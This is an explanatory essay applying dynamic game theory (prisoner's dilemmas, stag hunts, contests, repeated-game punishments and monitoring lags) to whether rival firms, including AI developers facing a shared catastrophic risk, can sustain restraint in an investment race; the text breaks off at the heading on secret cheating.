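# Can rival firms escape a costly investment race by colluding? What dynamic game theory says, and how it applies to AI developers

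## The investment dilemma and the terms needed to analyse it

Competing firms often spend money on things whose main effect is to move customers from one firm to another. For example, two airlines may add flights on the same route, or two soft-drink makers may double their advertising. A firm that does this alone gains at its rival's expense, but when both do it, the gains largely cancel while the costs remain, and both earn less than if neither had done it. Economists use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to analyse whether the rivals can stop together when each has a reason to carry on.

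Rival firms can sometimes escape a costly investment race by colluding, and game theorists can state the conditions fairly exactly. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a background paper to that year's prize in economics, lists what makes cooperation hard to sustain: many players, rare encounters, a short horizon, a high chance that outside events will end the relationship, and delay in seeing what the others have done. Firms are therefore more likely to hold back together if they are few, meet often in the market, expect to stay in it, and see each other's moves quickly. Investment adds a complication that matters less for prices, because a factory or a technical lead lasts, and one firm may get so far ahead that retaliation comes too late.

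### The running example

Suppose two firms, A and B, each earn a yearly profit of 10 (in any unit, say millions of dollars). Each must decide whether to invest in something like a bigger sales force, without seeing the other's decision. Investing costs 4 and takes 8 of profit from the rival if the rival does not also invest. If both invest, neither wins customers from the other, and each loses the 4 it spent.

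| | B holds back | B invests |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| **A invests** | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

A's profit comes first in each cell. A lone investor earns 10 − 4 + 8 = 14 and leaves its rival with 10 − 8 = 2. If both invest, each earns 10 − 4 = 6. Together the firms earn 20 if neither invests, 16 if one does and 12 if both do. Each investment lowers the total by its cost of 4, since the 8 is only a transfer between the firms.

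If B holds back, A earns 10 by holding back and 14 by investing. If B invests, A earns 2 by holding back and 6 by investing. Investing earns A 4 more either way, so A does not have to predict B's choice or know B's profits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument requires only that each player know its own profits. B is in the same position, so both invest and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had held back.

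A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by taking one action whatever the other does, but both do worse when both take it than when neither does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation devised an early version in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom gains by confessing. The dilemma depends on the payoffs. If investing cost 9 instead of 4, a lone investor would end up with 9, and neither firm would want to start. The first step in analysing a real pair of rivals is therefore to check whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

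The outcome in which both firms invest is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others'. If both invest, each earns 6, and a firm that switches alone drops to 2. If neither invests, each earns 10, and either can raise its profit to 14 by investing. If only one invests, the other can raise its profit from 2 to 6 by following. An equilibrium is stable in the sense that no player gains by switching alone, but it need not be a good result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flood and Dresher seem to have cared about their game because they thought it a counterexample to the view that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

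### Why a promise changes nothing

An obvious remedy is for the managers to talk first. Suppose A's chief executive tells B's, "We will hold back; please do the same." Economists call such a message cheap talk because sending it costs nothing and binds nobody. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests of whether a listener should believe it.

The first test is whether the speaker would want to keep the promise if the listener believed it. If B believes A and holds back, A earns 14 by breaking its word and 10 by keeping it, so the promise is not "self-committing". The second test is whether the speaker would make the promise only if it were true. A's promise fails this test too. If A means to hold back, it earns 10 when B holds back and 2 when B invests; if A means to invest, it earns 14 or 6. B's restraint is worth 8 to A in both cases, so A would make the same promise whether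 or not it meant it, and B learns nothing from hearing it. B has no use for the information anyway, because it would do best to invest even if it were certain that A would hold back.

If the firms signed a contract and a court made any firm that invested pay a penalty of more than 4, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did. But European competition law, for example, normally voids agreements between rivals to limit investment, so the firms cannot count on a court and need a self-enforcing arrangement.

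Farrell and Rabin acknowledge in a footnote that the theory is a little too pessimistic about talk. Studies of people playing the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes suggest that many want to cooperate as long as the other player does. It is unclear how far this applies to boards of directors with a great deal of money at risk. The experiment *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared messages with seeing what the other player did in the previous round, using several games that included the prisoner's dilemma. When the game's structure gave no reason to believe a message, seeing past actions helped more than talk.

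### One-shot, repeated and dynamic games

In a one-shot game, the firms choose once and never meet again, so the reasoning above is complete. In a repeated game, they face the same payoff table every period, and each firm can base its choice on what happened before. For example, B can hold back this year because A held back last year, then invest next year if A invests this year.

Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play their game a hundred times in a row, and the two did not defect every time. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, pointed out in comments on a draft of the report that the players' behaviour over a hundred rounds did not show that defecting in a single round would be irrational. He also distinguished a game with a known last round from one that goes on indefinitely, and observed that mutual restraint can be an equilibrium in the second, because each player can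 threaten to stop cooperating for good.

How much such a threat deters a firm depends on how much the firm cares about later profits. The discount factor, written δ, is the value today of one unit of profit next period, a number between 0 and 1. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, links it to the interest rate. If a firm can borrow and lend freely at rate R and faces no risk, then δ = 1/(1 + R). At 10% interest, δ is about 0.91. Profit two years away is multiplied by δ², profit three years away by δ³, and so on. A steady profit of 10 a year, starting now and never ending, is therefore worth 10/(1 − δ), or 110, today. A steady 6 is worth 66, so in the example permanent restraint is worth 44 more to a firm than permanent investment.

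Nash noted that a fixed chance of the game ending after each round has the same effect as a fixed interest rate. If there is also a 5% chance each year that the market will disappear, δ falls from 0.91 to 0.95/1.1, or about 0.86. δ also depends on the length of a period. Firms that can respond within a month discount the response far less than firms that need three years to build a plant.

A repeated game has the same payoff table every period, so it leaves out how last year's investment affects this year's profits and choices. In a dynamic game, as economists use the term here, actions change a state, which is whatever past choices have left behind that affects present profits and choices. For two manufacturers, the state might be each one's capacity. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives an example from work by Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit. A firm that builds an expensive plant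 with low running costs commits itself to a high output, and its competitors may respond by competing less aggressively. The plant can therefore pay for itself even if it raises the firm's average cost. A rival cannot undo the plant by retaliating next year, so it has to make its decisions with the plant already in place.

### Collusion, with and without an agreement

Economists call it collusion when rivals restrain competition together. Collusion is explicit if the firms communicate and agree, and tacit if each holds back only because it expects the others to hold back too, and to respond if it doesn't. In the running example, A might put off its investment for a year, B might notice and put off its own, and the two might continue this way for a decade without ever talking. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that tacit collusion "need not involve any 'collusion' in the legal sense", and suggest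 that lawyers might prefer the term "tacit coordination". Their analysis of the incentives does not depend on whether the firms have talked.

Talk may still help firms restrain themselves when the game repeats. Farrell and Rabin consider a producer who tells its only rival, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If both are patient enough and both understand this as a plan to return to ordinary competition after any cheating, each wants to keep to the plan as long as the other does. This makes the invitation self-committing, unlike a promise in the one-shot game. It remains suspect, because a firm that meant to cheat would also make it. Farrell and Rabin nevertheless think the law is right to disapprove of such conversations, citing experiments as well as common sense.

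None of this means that firms will collude. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory can identify which outcomes an industry could sustain but is little help in predicting which one it will reach. Two firms that could get 10 each by holding back may well remain at 6 each for years.

### The firms' interest and the public's

The table counts only the firms' profits, not the effects on buyers. Whether buyers should welcome the firms' restraint depends on what the investment would have done for them. If the investment is advertising that only moves customers between firms, buyers lose nothing when the firms hold back, and the firms save 8 between them. If it produces a better engine or a cheaper process, the firms still lose 8 between them when both invest, but buyers may gain more than 8, in which case the race is worth having. The firms want to escape the race equally in both cases, so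 their wish to escape is no evidence that escape would be good.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007), a later book chapter of the same title, includes the harm in the definition, in which firms coordinate to raise their profits to the detriment of consumers. Firms can do this without raising prices, by holding back technology, as in a case reported in DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). The European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen Group €875 million over the exhaust cleaning of new diesel cars. According to Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's antitrust chief, Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche all had the technology to reduce harmful emissions beyond what the law required, but colluded to limit its use. Buyers lost the chance of a cleaner car, and the collusion also harmed people who breathe the exhaust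 but were never customers.

### A race that wastes money and a race that risks disaster

In the diesel case, outsiders would have gained from more investment. When developing a technology may endanger outsiders, they can instead gain from less. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) distinguishes the older literature on research races, in which firms try to be first, from its own model, which it applies to AI developers. In that model, progress beyond what safety work can handle also exposes both firms to a shared disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms in the running example regret the race because it costs them money. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, development has no direct cost and both firms earn more if they advance equally, so the danger is their only shared reason to slow down.

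To see how a shared danger affects the incentives, suppose that in the running example, if one or both firms invest, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that reduces both firms' profits to zero. Expected profits are then as follows.

| | B holds back | B invests |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 1, 7 |
| **A invests** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back as well, since 10 is more than 7. If B invests, the danger exists anyway, and A prefers 3 to 1. Joint restraint and joint investment are both Nash equilibria, so the firms now have to trust each other to choose the better one. With these numbers, the game changes when the chance of disaster exceeds two in seven, about 29%. Below that, a lone investor still expects more than 10 and the prisoner's dilemma remains. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find the same division in a much richer model.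 When risk is low relative to the profits from further development, a firm continues regardless of what its rival does, but when risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

That paper begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, faced the question of whether he would support a pause as long as all his rivals joined it, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get. Taken at face value, their answers describe the second table. But an executive who faced the first table would also want his rivals to believe that he would stop if they did, so we can't tell from the answers alone which game the companies are in.

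Even a shared danger does not fully align the firms' interests with the public's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count a disaster only as lost profit. The two economists note that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they also counted everyone else's losses. Firms that consider only their own profits may therefore race at a level of risk that the public would reject. The older concern about buyers also remains. Critics of a slowdown in AI warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

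## Testing whether the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma

An analyst needs only three quantities for a first test of whether two rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. Investing costs c, takes profit s from a rival that holds back, and adds new profit m in the investor's own market, for example from people who would otherwise have bought nothing. In the running example, c is 4, s is 8 and m is 0.

### Deriving the condition

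If neither firm invests, each earns 10. If only one invests, it earns 10 − c + s + m and its rival earns 10 − s. If both invest, the gain and loss of s cancel, and each earns 10 − c + m.

Now compare A's choices. If B holds back, investing changes A's profit by (10 − c + s + m) − 10, which is s + m − c. If B invests, it changes A's profit by (10 − c + m) − (10 − s), which is also s + m − c. So A prefers to invest, whatever B does, when c is less than s + m. But if both invest, each ends up with c − m less than if neither had, so they regret the race when m is less than c. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma exactly when

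m < c < s + m.

In words, the investment costs more than it earns in the firm's own market, but less than it earns once we add the profit taken from the rival. The running example passes, since 0 < 4 < 8. (The test assumes that the investment hurts the rival; if the rival can copy what the investor learns, the result may reverse.)

Now suppose m is 5, perhaps because the bigger sales force also finds new customers. Then c is less than m, so the test fails.

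| | B holds back | B invests |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 2, 19 |
| **A invests** | 19, 2 | 11, 11 |

Both firms still invest, but each now earns 11, more than the 10 it would earn if both held back, so they have no reason to escape the race. Kenneth Oye, a political scientist, calls this deadlock in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), an essay on relations between states. One reluctant firm is enough to cause it. If m is 5 for A and 0 for B, joint restraint leaves B 4 better off and A 1 worse off, and A will refuse unless B pays it at least 1 a year to stay out. Trust and the threat of retaliation won't change A's mind, because they only help firms keep an agreement they want, and A doesn't want this one.

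The third case returns m to 0 and cuts s to 3. A lone investor now earns 10 − 4 + 3 = 9, so neither firm invests, whatever it expects the other to do. Oye calls this harmony. The firms are not colluding, though an outsider who saw both hold back might suspect it.

The size of the numbers matters too. Within a dilemma, joint restraint is worth c − m a year to each firm, and breaking it is worth s + m − c. In the running example, both amounts are 4. If m rises to 3, the firms are still in a dilemma, but restraint is worth only 1 and breaking it is worth 7. Oye argues that players who meet repeatedly are more likely to cooperate the more they gain from mutual restraint and the less they gain from defecting alone. Two industries can therefore both pass the test but differ greatly in how likely their firms are to cooperate.

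### Stag hunts

In all three cases, A gains or loses the same amount by investing, regardless of what B does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same additive pattern in simple exchanges, where two people each decide whether to hand over something the other values more. Many investments don't fit this pattern, because their value depends on whether the rival has made them too.

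Suppose each firm can spend 4 on a stock of patents. A firm with patents can sue a rival that has none. The lawsuit costs the rival 8 in damages, legal fees and lost sales, but the winner keeps only 3 after paying its own lawyers. If both firms have patents, neither dares to sue.

| | B holds back | B invests |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 2, 9 |
| **A invests** | 9, 2 | 6, 6 |

If B holds back, A prefers to hold back too, since 10 is more than 9. If B invests, A prefers to invest in patents too, for protection, since 6 is more than 2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, but can each catch a hare alone. The disaster table in the previous section has the same structure.

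The firms need no punishment here, because a firm that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too. But they may need a lot of assurance that their rivals will do so. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, then on average A earns 10p + 2(1 − p) from holding back and 9p + 6(1 − p) from investing. Holding back is better only if p is above 80%. A firm that has no idea what its rival will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, expects 6 from holding back and 7.5 from investing. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls investing the "risk-dominant" equilibrium in such a case. Assurance is harder to get with more firms. With five firms, if each rival is 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four do is only about 66%, and one firm with patents is enough to hurt the rest.

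In the disaster example, the need for assurance depends on the chance of disaster. Between about 29% and 44%, investing is the safer bet for an uninformed firm. Above 44%, holding back is the safer bet as well as the better joint outcome.

Promises are more useful in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. If B believes A's promise to hold back and holds back too, A wants to keep the promise, so it passes the first of Farrell and Rabin's two tests. It fails the second because A would want B to hold back even if A were secretly buying patents, since A would then earn 9 instead of 6. Each firm therefore has reason to want to see the other's patent filings as well as hear its promise. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay on agreements to stop AI development, likewise argues that once both sides are sure the other will comply, a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement,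 and that the hard part is verification and assurance.

A prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement, but a penalty can turn it into a stag hunt. In the running example, a fine of 5 for investing while the rival holds back would cut the lone investor's payoff from 14 to 9, which gives the same payoffs as the patent table. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) maps such changes systematically. Swapping the ranks of the two highest payoffs turns a dilemma into a stag hunt, and then swapping the two lowest produces a game in which everyone's incentives favour cooperation.

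Firms can sometimes create their own penalty for cheating. Oye cites work by the economist Oliver Williamson on assets that lose their value if an arrangement breaks down, such as specialised machine tools or training. A firm that invests in them has less to gain from cheating. But Oye warns that such moves can also leave a firm more exposed if the other side cheats, so it may hesitate to go first.

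### Chicken

Now suppose each firm can build a plant in a market that has room for only one more. A lone builder earns 14 and its rival 5. If both build, the price collapses and each earns 2.

| | B holds back | B invests |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 5, 14 |
| **A invests** | 14, 5 | 2, 2 |

A wants to build if B doesn't and to stay out if B does. This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. It has two equilibria in which one firm builds and the other stays out, and each firm prefers the one in which it builds. In a third equilibrium, each firm builds with probability 4/7, so both build about a third of the time.

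The firms first need a way to settle who builds. One might visibly commit itself before the other, or they might take turns in different markets. If they want neither plant built, they face the same problem as in a prisoner's dilemma, since either would build if it were sure the other wouldn't. Meeting repeatedly may even make matters worse. Oye points out that in repeated chicken a player may refuse to give way now to teach the other to give way later, although a credible policy of replying in kind can offset this. So two firms that have competed for decades won't necessarily find restraint easy.

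### How much of a prize the rivals spend

The tables allow only two choices, but a firm usually decides how much to spend. Economists often analyse this with a model by Gordon Tullock, in which n firms compete for a prize worth V and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) also covers a version in which the firms divide the prize in proportion to their spending, which is closer to competition for market share. With the simplest assumptions, the two versions give the same answer.

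Suppose A spends x and the others together spend X. A can expect Vx/(x + X) − x. One more unit of spending raises its expected winnings by VX/(x + X)², and A keeps spending until that has fallen to 1, the cost of the unit. If all the firms are alike, each spends the same and X is (n − 1)x. Putting this in and solving for x gives

x = V(n − 1)/n².

With a prize of V = 100, two firms spend 25 each, or 50 in all. Five firms spend 16 each, or 80 in all. Each firm spends less as the number of firms, n, grows, but together they spend a larger share of the prize, (n − 1)/n.

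Each firm expects a profit of 25 if there are two firms and 4 if there are five. If they all spent nothing and shared the prize equally, each would get 50 with two firms or 20 with five. Five firms together waste more of the prize than two do, but each firm gains less from stopping the waste, 16 instead of 25.

The best amount for a firm to spend depends on how much its rival spends. If B spends 4, A should spend 16; if B spends 100, A should spend nothing. Yet both firms do worse in equilibrium than they would if both spent less. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's terms, the game is therefore an "equilibrium PD" rather than a "dominance PD".

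In the model, firms also have a reason not to demand too large a cut in spending from each other. If two firms agree to spend nothing, each expects a profit of 50, but either can take the whole prize by spending 1, for a profit of 99. If they agree to spend 10 each, each expects 40, and a firm that cheats does best by spending about 22, for an expected profit of about 47. The looser agreement costs each firm 10 but cuts the gain from cheating from 49 to about 7.

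These numbers assume that the prize and the number of firms are fixed. Because the prize is fixed, the spending creates nothing of value, so m is 0 in the earlier test. If firms could enter the contest at a cost of 4, they would keep entering until each expected to earn just 4 before that cost, which happens at five firms. If entry cost nothing, total spending would approach the whole prize. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison recall in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking* that Tullock's original 1967 account had rivals spending exactly a dollar to capture a dollar.

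The order of moves also affects how much rivals spend. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that when players move one after another, a small number of them can spend almost as much as the prize is worth, although with only two the order makes no difference. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) find that in contests with many rounds, such as a tug-of-war, a "discouragement effect" often keeps total spending below the value of the prize, even if the rounds can go on for ever. They also find that a volatile environment can push total spending close to that value.

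In the basic model, firms spend the same share of a large prize as of a small one, but this can change with different assumptions about the value of money or the cost of effort. Dickson and colleagues assume that each extra unit of prize is worth less to a firm than the last. Firms may then spend more than a small prize is worth, but much less than a large prize is worth. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) instead assumes that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, and finds the opposite pattern, with firms overspending on large prizes. So it's unsafe to apply the 50% and 80% figures to an industry without knowing which assumption fits it better.

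*Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that people in laboratories also tend to spend more than the formula predicts, though experiments support most of the theory's predictions about what raises or lowers spending. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) revisits data from 30 Tullock contests, in which earlier researchers had found that the excess grows with the number of contestants. The formula may therefore understate the waste in an industry with many firms.

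Heavy spending alone doesn't prove that anyone miscalculated, however. In *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, Baye, Kovenock and De Vries study contests in which the top spender always wins. Sensible players choose their spending at random, and on average their total spending is no more than the prize is worth. Yet the total exceeds the prize's value in half of two-player contests, and in 44% of contests with very many players.

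### Misjudging the payoffs

Firms in a race see only one cell of the table, the one in which both invest. They have to guess the payoffs in the others, and the figures they do see can mislead them. Suppose the executives of two airlines complain that their new lounges are a waste of money because neither airline has gained market share. When both invest, we should expect shares to stay steady whatever m is. If the lounges have attracted travellers who would have taken the train, m may be greater than c, which would put the airlines in deadlock. In that case, closing the lounges together would reduce both airlines' profits, and when one reopened its lounges, the other would gladly do the same.

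An analyst can do better by comparing each firm's profit, before the cost of the investment, across similar markets. The difference between markets where both firms invested and markets where neither did is an estimate of m. A lone investor's extra profit is an estimate of s + m. But firms in a fierce race may have invested in every market, which would make these comparisons impossible.

Firms may also call an investment wasteful when buyers value it, as with the better engine mentioned earlier. Suppose the improvement costs each of two carmakers 4 and is worth 9 to each one's customers, but competition holds prices down, so each firm collects only 1 of the 9. With s at 8, the firms are in a true dilemma, since 1 < 4 < 1 + 8. Holding back together would save them 6 in total and cost their customers 16. The executives could sincerely and correctly say that the race loses them money, but the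 loss arises because buyers keep most of the benefit.

The opposite mistake is to invest when nobody should. Suppose s is really 3, but each firm overrates its own sales force and believes s is 8. Both invest, and each earns 6 instead of 10. They won't discover their mistake from the result, because when both invest, each earns 6 whether s is 3 or 8. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) studies players who overestimate the effect of their own effort. Such players can together spend more than the prize is worth, and overconfidence draws more of them into the contest. But when overconfidence is already high relative to the number of players, more of it makes them spend less.

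Wagner, in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts between states that scholars had used them to explain. Oye draws a practical rule from this. An analyst should first suspect the more common explanation for a conflict, that the parties have no common interest, before asking why they failed to act on one. For rival firms, this means first checking whether the race is profitable.

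If the firms have misread their own payoffs, better information may do more to change their behavior than any threat. Oye gives an example from Cold War arms talks. American negotiators tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, hoping to change what the Soviets thought they stood to gain.

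## Working out whether retaliation can enforce restraint

Suppose two firms correctly believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. No court will enforce a deal between them, so each must deter the other from investing by threatening to retaliate. The threat works if the profit a firm would later lose by investing, after discounting, is at least as large as its immediate gain.

### The critical discount factor

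The simplest threat is the grim trigger, a strategy that holds back until anyone invests and then invests for ever. In the running example, two firms that follow it earn 10 a year each. A firm that cheats earns 14 in the first year. After that its rival invests every year, so the best it can do is to invest as well and earn 6. It gains 4 once and loses 4 every year from next year on. That stream of losses is worth 4δ/(1 − δ) today, so cheating does not pay if

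4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4,

which means that δ must be at least 0.5.

The threat is also credible. Once either firm has invested, each expects the other to invest every year. Given that expectation, a firm earns 6 by investing and 2 by holding back, so it is better off retaliating. Game theorists call such a plan a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by departing from it, whatever has happened so far.

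For other payoffs, recall that investing costs c, brings in m from the firm's own market and takes s from a rival that holds back. Cheating gains s + m − c once and then loses c − m a year. It does not pay if δ(c − m)/(1 − δ) is at least s + m − c, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ 1 − (c − m)/s.

The term c − m is the waste, the part of the investment's cost that it fails to earn back. More waste makes restraint easier, because cheating is less profitable and a return to racing is more costly. If c rises from 4 to 6 in the running example, the threshold for δ falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If c stays at 4 but m is 3, holding back saves each firm only 1 a year, and the threshold rises to 0.875. Restraint is also harder when a firm can take more from its rival by cheating. If s rises from 8 to 16 in the running example, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

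With yearly decisions and 10% interest, δ is about 0.91, so the firms in the running example easily meet the condition. They would fail to meet it only if they also thought the market had more than a 45% chance of disappearing each year.

No harsher threat could lower their threshold, because a firm that invests every year earns at least 6 whatever its rival does, and the grim trigger already limits a cheating firm to 6. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) includes a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. When δ is below one half, the only equilibrium has both players defecting in every period. At exactly one half, many other equilibria appear, so a small change in patience can greatly change what firms could achieve.

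### More than two firms

Now suppose there are n firms, and a lone investor takes 8 from each of the others. With three firms, it earns 10 − 4 + 16 = 22. If everyone invests, the gains and losses still cancel and each firm earns 6, so the yearly loss after cheating is still only 4. In general the cheat takes (n − 1)s instead of s, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ 1 − (c − m)/((n − 1)s).

Three firms need a δ of 0.75 and five need 0.875. At 10% interest, six firms could just sustain restraint and seven could not.

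The number of firms matters here because a firm that cheats can take more when it has more rivals. If it could win only 8 in total, however many rivals it had, the threshold would stay at 0.5. With five firms, though, each of the other four would then lose only 2 and might not notice.

### Restraint is one equilibrium among many

The argument does not depend on these particular payoffs. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) shows that players who discount the future little enough can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than an equilibrium of the one-shot game would. They do this by threatening to return to that equilibrium forever if anyone deviates.

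The folk theorem covers a wider range of outcomes. It requires only that each player get more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that credible threats can sustain any such outcome between two players if both are patient enough. With three or more players, the game must also allow players to reward those who carry out a punishment.

In the running example, both results allow 10 each, but they also allow many other outcomes. The firms could take turns investing, averaging 8 each. A could invest every fourth year while B never does, so A averages 11 and B averages 8. If both firms are patient enough, B will accept this because the alternative is 6. Racing every year is also an equilibrium at any δ, since a firm that expects its rival to invest whatever happens can do no better than invest too.

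So restraint requires enough patience, but patience doesn't guarantee it. The game can have many equilibria, which the economist Jean Tirole called "an embarrassment of riches". An analyst who finds that δ is above the threshold therefore still needs a reason to think the firms will settle on restraint, and on the same version of it.

### Shorter and harsher punishments

Other threats can sometimes deter cheating better than permanent retaliation. Work by Dilip Abreu, which Fudenberg and Maskin summarise, shows that one simple rule can sustain any outcome that credible threats can sustain. After any cheating, players switch to whichever equilibrium is worst for the cheat, regardless of what happened before. That equilibrium can begin with a short, severe punishment and then return to cooperation.

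Suppose the firms in the running example can also sell below cost for a year. If both do, each loses 5. If only one does, the other earns 0. The firms plan to answer any cheating with a one-year price war, in which both sell below cost, and then resume holding back. If either firm doesn't sell below cost that year, the price war starts again the following year.

A firm that cheats gains 4 now and earns −5 instead of 10 next year, a loss of 15. This deters cheating if 15δ is at least 4, or δ is at least about 0.27. The firms must also be willing to fight the war, and their reason to do so is the return to 10 afterward. A firm that sits out the war saves 5 this year but faces another war next year, earning −5 instead of 10. So 15δ must be at least 5, and δ at least one third. Firms with a δ of 0.4 are too impatient for the grim trigger, but they could hold back under this plan.

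### When the firms know which year is the last

The threat of retaliation can restrain a firm only if there is a later period in which to carry it out. Suppose both firms know that their market will close after ten years. In year ten, neither can be punished later, so both invest. In year nine, both know that they will invest next year whatever they do now, so they have no reason to hold back. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so both firms invest from year one, and this is true however long the fixed horizon is.

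Yet Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge anecdotal and experimental evidence of cooperation in long games with a fixed end. They discuss an explanation by David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson, in which each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is irrational. If A might be the kind of firm that holds back and retaliates even when this costs it money, then even a rational A has a reason to behave like that firm until near the end, so that B keeps holding back. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this explanation again allows too many outcomes. By choosing the right kind of irrationality, a theorist can support any outcome that endless repetition could support, however small the chance of irrationality.

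Another explanation applies when the one-shot game has both a good and a bad equilibrium, as the stag hunt over patents did. The firms can then plan to play the good equilibrium in the last year only if everyone has held back until then. The evidence is discouraging. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory work, describes an experiment in which a prisoner's dilemma led into a final game of this kind. People's choices in the final game depended little on whether they had cooperated in the round before, so they do not seem to have used that game as a reward or a threat.

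Most firms don't know which year will be their last, and a constant chance of ending only lowers δ. The danger is an end date that everyone knows in advance, such as the expiry of a licence that the whole market depends on. Experiments support this, though not uniformly. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games that ended at random with games of the same expected length that had a fixed end, and found that people cooperated significantly more when the end was random. A later experiment on contributions to a public good found no such difference in overall contributions, although contributions fell more sharply between the first and last rounds when players knew the end.

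### Whether the firms would renegotiate instead

Suppose A has cheated, and the grim trigger now calls for both firms to invest forever, earning 6 a year each. B might suggest that they return to restraint and earn 10 each, which would benefit both firms. If A foresees this, it has no reason to fear retaliation, so it cheats. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) argue that threats are implausible when punishing one player hurts the others too. They show that in many games the prospect of renegotiation strictly limits the cooperation that players can sustain.

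The firms can meet this objection with a punishment that benefits the victim. Suppose a firm that cheats must hold back the following year while its rival invests, after which both return to restraint. In the punishment year the cheater earns 2 and the victim earns 14, so the victim has no reason to call it off. A firm that cheats gains 4 now and loses 8 next year, which deters any firm whose δ is at least 0.5. A cheater that refuses the punishment also gains 4, because it earns 6 instead of 2, but it must then take the punishment a year later, when it would otherwise have earned 10, so it loses the same 8. The threshold for sustaining restraint therefore remains 0.5.

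The price war described earlier has no such protection, because it costs the victim exactly as much as the cheat. Firms that deter each other with a punishment that hurts them both will also be the most tempted to cancel it. Penance also has a practical weakness, since the cheat has to admit its fault and then lose customers without fighting back.

Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a laboratory test by Embrey, Fréchette and Stacchetti. Two partners chose how much effort to put into a joint project, and could suggest plans through structured, non-binding messages. In one version, the experimenters added a medium level of effort that, in theory, partners who expected to renegotiate could sustain, unlike the high level. The partners rarely chose it. But cooperative partners used more forgiving strategies where, in theory, punishments should be short. So the prospect of renegotiation may affect how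 long people punish without limiting how much they try to cooperate.

### Slow detection

So far, a cheat's rivals have noticed within one period. Suppose instead that they take L periods, a delay known as the monitoring lag. The cheat now collects its extra 4 in each of those periods before retaliation begins. Its total gain is worth 4(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) today, where δ^L is δ multiplied by itself L times, and its later losses are worth 4δ^L/(1 − δ). Cheating does not pay if

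δ^L ≥ 0.5.

If L is 4, δ must be at least about 0.84. The same substitution works with more firms, as long as a firm that cheats still takes 8 from each of the others.

| Number of firms | Lowest δ if L = 1 | Lowest δ if L = 4 | Longest lag at 10% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 7.3 years |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 3.0 years |
| 5 | 0.875 | 0.97 | 1.4 years |

Two firms can be very slow to catch a cheat, but five must do so within about seventeen months. If the market also has a 5% chance of disappearing each year, the five firms must do so within eleven months.

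Retaliation also deters less the longer a rival takes to respond. If B discovers A's new plant at once but needs three years to build its own, A earns extra profit for those three years. A's plant will still be there when B's opens, which weakens the retaliation further.

### Secret cheating

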